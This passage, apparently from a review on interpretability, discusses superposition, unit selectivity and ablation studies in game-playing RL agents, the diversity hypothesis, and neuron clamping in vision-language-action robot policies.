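Even if the unit axes are special, an agent may need to track more features than a layer has units. If only a few features are present at a time, the network can give features overlapping directions with little interference, and a single unit will then respond to several unrelated features.

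Two units are enough to store three features this way. Let k, e and d be 1 when a key, an enemy or a door is present and 0 otherwise, and place their directions 120 degrees apart:

unit 1 = k − 0.5·e − 0.5·d

unit 2 = 0.87·e − 0.87·d

Unit 1 responds to all three features. The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction, adding the products and setting negative results to zero. When only a key is present, the units are at 1 and 0, and the reading is 1 for the key and 0 for the enemy and the door. An enemy or a door alone is read equally well. The readings are wrong when features occur together. If a key and an enemy are both present, each has a reading of 0.5, and if all three features are present, both units are at 0 and the network detects none of them.

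An experimenter who looked only at unit 1's strongest responses would call it a key unit, and interventions would seem to support this. Silencing the unit when a key is present stops the network from registering the key, and clamping it to 1 when only an enemy is present makes the network register a key. But the clamp also lowers the reading for the enemy from 1 to 0.25, so the agent might walk into the enemy. The experimenter would discover this only by testing how the agent reacts to enemies as well as keys.

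Whether single channels in game agents mix several signals depends on how crowded their layers are. Eleven of the 128 channels in one layer of the maze agent track the cheese, and the Sokoban agent has 20 channels for pushes in four directions. A network short of room would be unlikely to store similar information so many times. Still, a channel that duplicates another's signal can also carry other information. Resampling the maze agent's eleven channels sometimes changed its action even when the cheese was in the same place, and 29 of the Sokoban channels respond to several directions of movement. The sparse autoencoder test on the Heist agent could not rule out such mixing, because the autoencoder may have copied the channels.

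### Selectivity and importance

A different objection grants that some units are clearly tuned and denies that they matter more than the rest. Morcos and colleagues gave each unit in their image classifiers a selectivity index,

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for one class and 0.1 for the rest scores 0.8. If the network relied mainly on its selective units, silencing them should have hurt more than silencing others. As described at the start, selectivity hardly predicted the damage in a dense network, and in a convolutional one the more selective channels tended to matter less.

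Nearly all of that negative relation came from early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. The index gives a low score to a unit with a little information about many classes, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information and got similar results.

Zhou and colleagues replied that the damage should be measured in individual classes rather than by overall accuracy. In a network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of place, they silenced a channel that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. With 365 classes of equal size, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points. More than half of the channels in the same layer caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when silenced. Chance will inflate the largest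 of 365 drops, but they also used the largest drop when they tested random directions, which controls for this.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple model to predict, from a channel's selectivity for every class, which class would lose the most accuracy when that channel was removed. It was right for 38 percent of the channels in two networks it was not trained on. That is far better than chance, but labeling a channel by its selectivity would still often identify the wrong class. The two teams' findings are compatible, since removing a channel can greatly reduce accuracy on bedrooms while having almost no effect on average accuracy across all classes.

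Both teams silenced units in finished networks, which can't reveal whether a network needed to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training by minimising

loss = classification error − α · (average selectivity index)

A negative α discourages selectivity, and a positive one encourages it. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, a network trained with α = −1 had an average selectivity of 0.22, compared with 0.35 in the ordinary network, and its accuracy rose from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 while accuracy stayed about the same as in the ordinary network. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25 percent.

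The argument about axes suggests that a network could have avoided the penalty by shifting its selectivity from single units into mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching each layer for the most selective mixtures. As the penalty increased, these mixtures also became less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they barely changed. Some of the selectivity in these layers near the output may therefore only have moved from single units to mixtures.

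The experiment shows that these networks can work without much of the selectivity they normally learn, but an ordinary network may still use its selective units. Similarly, an agent with an LSTM solved Lin and colleagues' maze without localized place fields, which leaves open whether an agent that has such fields uses them.

All three studies concern selectivity for image classes, and Morcos and colleagues were unsure whether their results extend to selectivity for simpler features. The problem with averages also applies to agents, though, because total score hides damage just as overall accuracy does. Researchers should measure a lesion's effect in the situations where the unit's label implies that it matters. Mini and colleagues' resampling had a small average effect across all the squares of a maze, but it often changed the agent's choice at the decision square.

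The clearest example in an agent comes from *Understanding RL vision*. To blind the CoinRun agent to an object, the researchers took the direction v that stood for it and multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − v·vᵀ / |v|²

where I is the identity matrix. This makes the next layer ignore any activation along v. Because v was close to a single channel, the edit was nearly the same as silencing that channel. They tested each agent on 10,000 levels, and the table gives the share of levels that it failed, by what it ran into.

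| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The damage fell almost entirely where the labels predicted, which is good evidence that the agent uses these near-single channels to avoid the objects they respond to. Some of the collisions with enemies moving right may have involved enemies that had just turned round.

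The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.20 percent of levels because of them. The edit caused about 39 percent as many extra failures, so the agent must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

A unit for a rare danger can affect an agent's total score more than a unit for a rare class affects a classifier's accuracy, because an agent that misses one buzzsaw loses the level, while a classifier that misreads one picture can still get the next one right. Leavitt and Morcos's method would work for agents too. Training a maze agent with a penalty on channels that track the cheese would test whether the agent needs such channels to find the cheese.

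### Where convolution puts the meaning

Convolution ties each position in a map to a patch of the image, so the location a unit marks comes largely from the architecture. Even before training, when an object moves across the image, the response moves across the map with it, except for edge effects and the effects of coarser grids.

Convolution applies the same weights at every position, so a channel's ability to mark cheese anywhere in the maze is not evidence that the agent learned, or needed, a separate marker for each place. Convolution also helps the Sokoban agent's path channels represent the square involved in a move, but the agent had to learn through training to represent the move's direction and how far ahead it is.

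The argument is weaker against the clamping results. The architecture explains why an activation corresponds to a place, but not why the agent moves toward a place where the activation is high. Later layers had to learn to turn a position on the map into a step in the right direction.

How much of the "where" is built in also depends on depth, because patches grow from layer to layer. If a layer's window is n units wide, and neighbouring units in the layer's input lie s pixels apart, the patch widens by

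(n − 1) · s

pixels. The CoinRun network in *Understanding RL vision* starts with a 7 × 7 window, then halves the grid by pooling and applies two 5 × 5 windows. A unit in the layer with the object detectors therefore receives input from a patch 24 pixels wide, in an image 64 pixels wide. Two layers further on, the same sum gives 78 pixels, which is more than the whole image. A unit there can respond to something far from its own position, so a claim that it marks a particular place needs evidence from its activations.

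Even when a network applies the same weights across the whole image, a channel direction can mean different things at different positions. The CoinRun channel direction that detects coins also responds to a white square in the top left corner of the image, where the game displays the agent's horizontal speed. White means the agent is moving right at full speed. The agent always appears in the centre of the screen and coins never appear in the left half, so the two signals never occur in the same place.

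In this case, a single position has a clearer meaning than its channel. Units on the right of the map can signal coins, and units in the top left corner can signal speed. Averaging the channel over all positions would mix the two signals, and silencing the whole channel might affect both the agent's response to coins and its control of its speed. Experimenters can resolve this form of polysemanticity by mapping the channel position by position, as the researchers did.

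### Do varied training levels make units readable?

*Understanding RL vision* proposes that whether a network's features are readable depends on its training. Under its diversity hypothesis, a network should develop readable features for aspects of its training examples that vary a lot, such as the arrangement of objects, but not for aspects that vary little.

An agent trained on a few levels can memorize them, so it doesn't need to learn features that also work elsewhere. An agent trained on many levels has to learn features that generalize, and people can interpret only fairly general features. The researchers don't expect diverse levels to always be enough to produce interpretable features, because a feature must also be relevant to the task.

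The idea came from CoinRun, a game that generates its level layouts at random but reuses a handful of visual patterns and simple rules. Correspondingly, the researchers found readable features mainly in the layer that locates objects. Earlier layers seemed to have memorised combinations of colours, and later layers contained mixtures that were hard to decipher.

To test the hypothesis, they trained two agents at each of seven training set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two researchers rated eight features of each agent. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same objects and affected the agent's value estimate in a sensible way. The table gives the average of the four ratings and the two agents' average success rate on unseen levels.

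| Training levels | Features rated interpretable | Success on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 63% |
| 300 | 13% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 99% |

The rise between 1,000 and 30,000 levels is too large to be noise, but the ratings are rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 percent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 percent. The raters didn't know how many levels each agent had trained on, but they could partly infer it, because an agent that has memorised its levels has a smoother value estimate. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The article calls the hypothesis highly unproven.

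The ratings also favour features that correspond to visible objects, such as coins and enemies. The agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level lasts, and it used irrelevant background objects to tell how far along it was. A feature that tracks the time left in a level is meaningful, but a rater looking for coins and enemies would not rate it highly. Part of the trend may therefore reflect how easily people recognise a feature.

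Later work on agents offers only indirect evidence. The maze, Heist and Sokoban agents were all trained on many varied levels, and all have some readable channels, as the hypothesis predicts. But these studies didn't compare them with agents trained on a few levels, so they can't show that diversity was necessary.

Di Langosco and colleagues' 15 maze networks, each trained with the cheese in a larger region than the last, could provide a better test. The cheese was always in the same square when the first network was trained, so that agent could find it by heading for the square, without detecting the cheese. If the hypothesis is right, the first network should therefore have few cheese-tracking channels and the later ones should have more. An automatic score for how closely a channel's peak follows the cheese would avoid the problems with human raters.

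Even an interpretable feature may not reveal the agent's goal. In CoinRun, every level ends with a coin and a long wall. If the value estimate needs to rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. These solutions are almost equivalent during training. When Di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, agents trained with it at the end of the level often ran past it to the end. The training levels were varied enough for the network to learn to detect coins, but because the coin was always at the end, the agents did not learn to treat it as the goal.

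### Neurons in large robot policies

Researchers best understand the units of small agents, which have a few million weights at most. A larger model has to handle many more concepts, so its neurons may be harder to label individually. Experiments on robots have begun to test this with vision-language-action models, which start as models of images and text and then learn to output a robot's movements. These models learn the movements mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations, so the experiments are better evidence about the effects of size than about those of reinforcement learning.

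Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, and π0-FAST, with 3 billion. They labelled neurons by their outgoing weights. The feed-forward part of each layer computes

output = Σ f_i · w_i

where f_i is the activation of neuron i and w_i is a fixed vector. This vector lies in the same space as the model's final output, so the researchers could list the words that it makes more likely. They then chose 10 or 20 neurons whose words suggested a concept such as "fast" and clamped all of them to the same value.

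This labelling doesn't depend on the robot's behaviour, so it doesn't guarantee that clamping a neuron will have the expected effect. However, the standard for a label was low. In a random sample, Häon and colleagues counted a neuron as having a pattern if at least four of its top 30 words shared one. A neuron with several unrelated groups of words could meet this standard, so the count does not rule out superposition.

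In ten simulated tasks, clamping "fast" neurons in OpenVLA produced movements 27.7 percent larger on average than clamping "slow" ones. The difference could mean that the "fast" neurons sped the robot up or that the "slow" ones slowed it down. A test of π0-FAST with a real robot arm included more controls. Over 10 runs per condition, clamping "low" neurons gave the lowest paths and clamping "slow" neurons gave the smallest movements. Clamping "high", "fast" or random neurons made little difference. In the speed test, the arm carried out the unmodified model's movements while the researchers recorded the movements the clamped model would have made, so the arm itself never slowed down.

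Two of the four labels passed on the real arm. Häon and colleagues suggest that the other two may have failed because the model already treated its normal movements as high and fast. They also found that a neuron's meaning could shift between models and tasks.

Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured the drawbacks of such clamps. They say that neurons in these models are often polysemantic, and they removed by hand any candidates that promoted unrelated words. This left 10 neurons for their own method, which they compared with fixed clamps in the style of Häon and colleagues. The table gives results from four sets of simulated tasks for a fixed clamp at 20 meant to raise the arm.

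| Task set | Average height, no clamp | Average height, clamp at 20 | Success, no clamp | Success, clamp at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.832 m | 0.723 m | 58.0% | 10.0% |
| Goal | 1.056 m | 1.041 m | 77.5% | 41.0% |
| Object | 0.212 m | 0.203 m | 72.0% | 33.5% |
| Spatial | 1.068 m | 1.058 m | 78.0% | 25.0% |

At this strength, clamping mostly disrupted the robot. Average success fell from 71.4 to 27.4 percent, and the arm was slightly lower on average in all four sets. Babu and colleagues prefer to add up the arm's height above a threshold over the whole run, and this total rose in two of the four sets. But failed runs may last longer, which would raise the total even if the arm moved no higher. A clamp of the same strength meant to increase speed cut success to 1.8 percent, and average speed rose in two sets and fell in two.

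Their own method adjusts the activations as the robot moves. With a controller trained by reinforcement learning, the robot's success rate averaged 73.9 percent when steering height and 76.1 percent when steering speed. But the arm's average height stayed within 3 centimetres of its normal value in every set, so the controller may have preserved success largely by intervening less. The controller also earned reward for completing the task, which could explain why the robot succeeded slightly more often than it did without steering.

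These experiments clamped groups of neurons, so even the successes don't show that any one neuron has the meaning of its label. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, extend the approach to models that follow spoken-style directions through a building. They also choose neurons by the words they promote, and clamp groups with opposite meanings in opposite directions. An experimenter could separate the neurons' contributions by clamping each one alone and then clamping the group without it, as with the toy agent's redundant units.

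Resampling, which copies internal activations from one run into another, can make the predictions more specific. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes tests of this kind on a robot policy. If the activations encode which object the instruction names, the arm should reach for a different object. If they encode where objects are, it should reach for the place where the requested object stood in the other image. Testing the maze agent's channels this way would need a second object to collect, because the two predictions coincide when the maze contains only cheese.

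In large policies too, what activations respond to can differ from how they affect behavior. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the arrangement of a policy's activations with the results of causal tests. The two disagreed for direction words in one of the models, GR00T N1.7, so the arrangement of its activations would have been a poor guide to what moved the robot.
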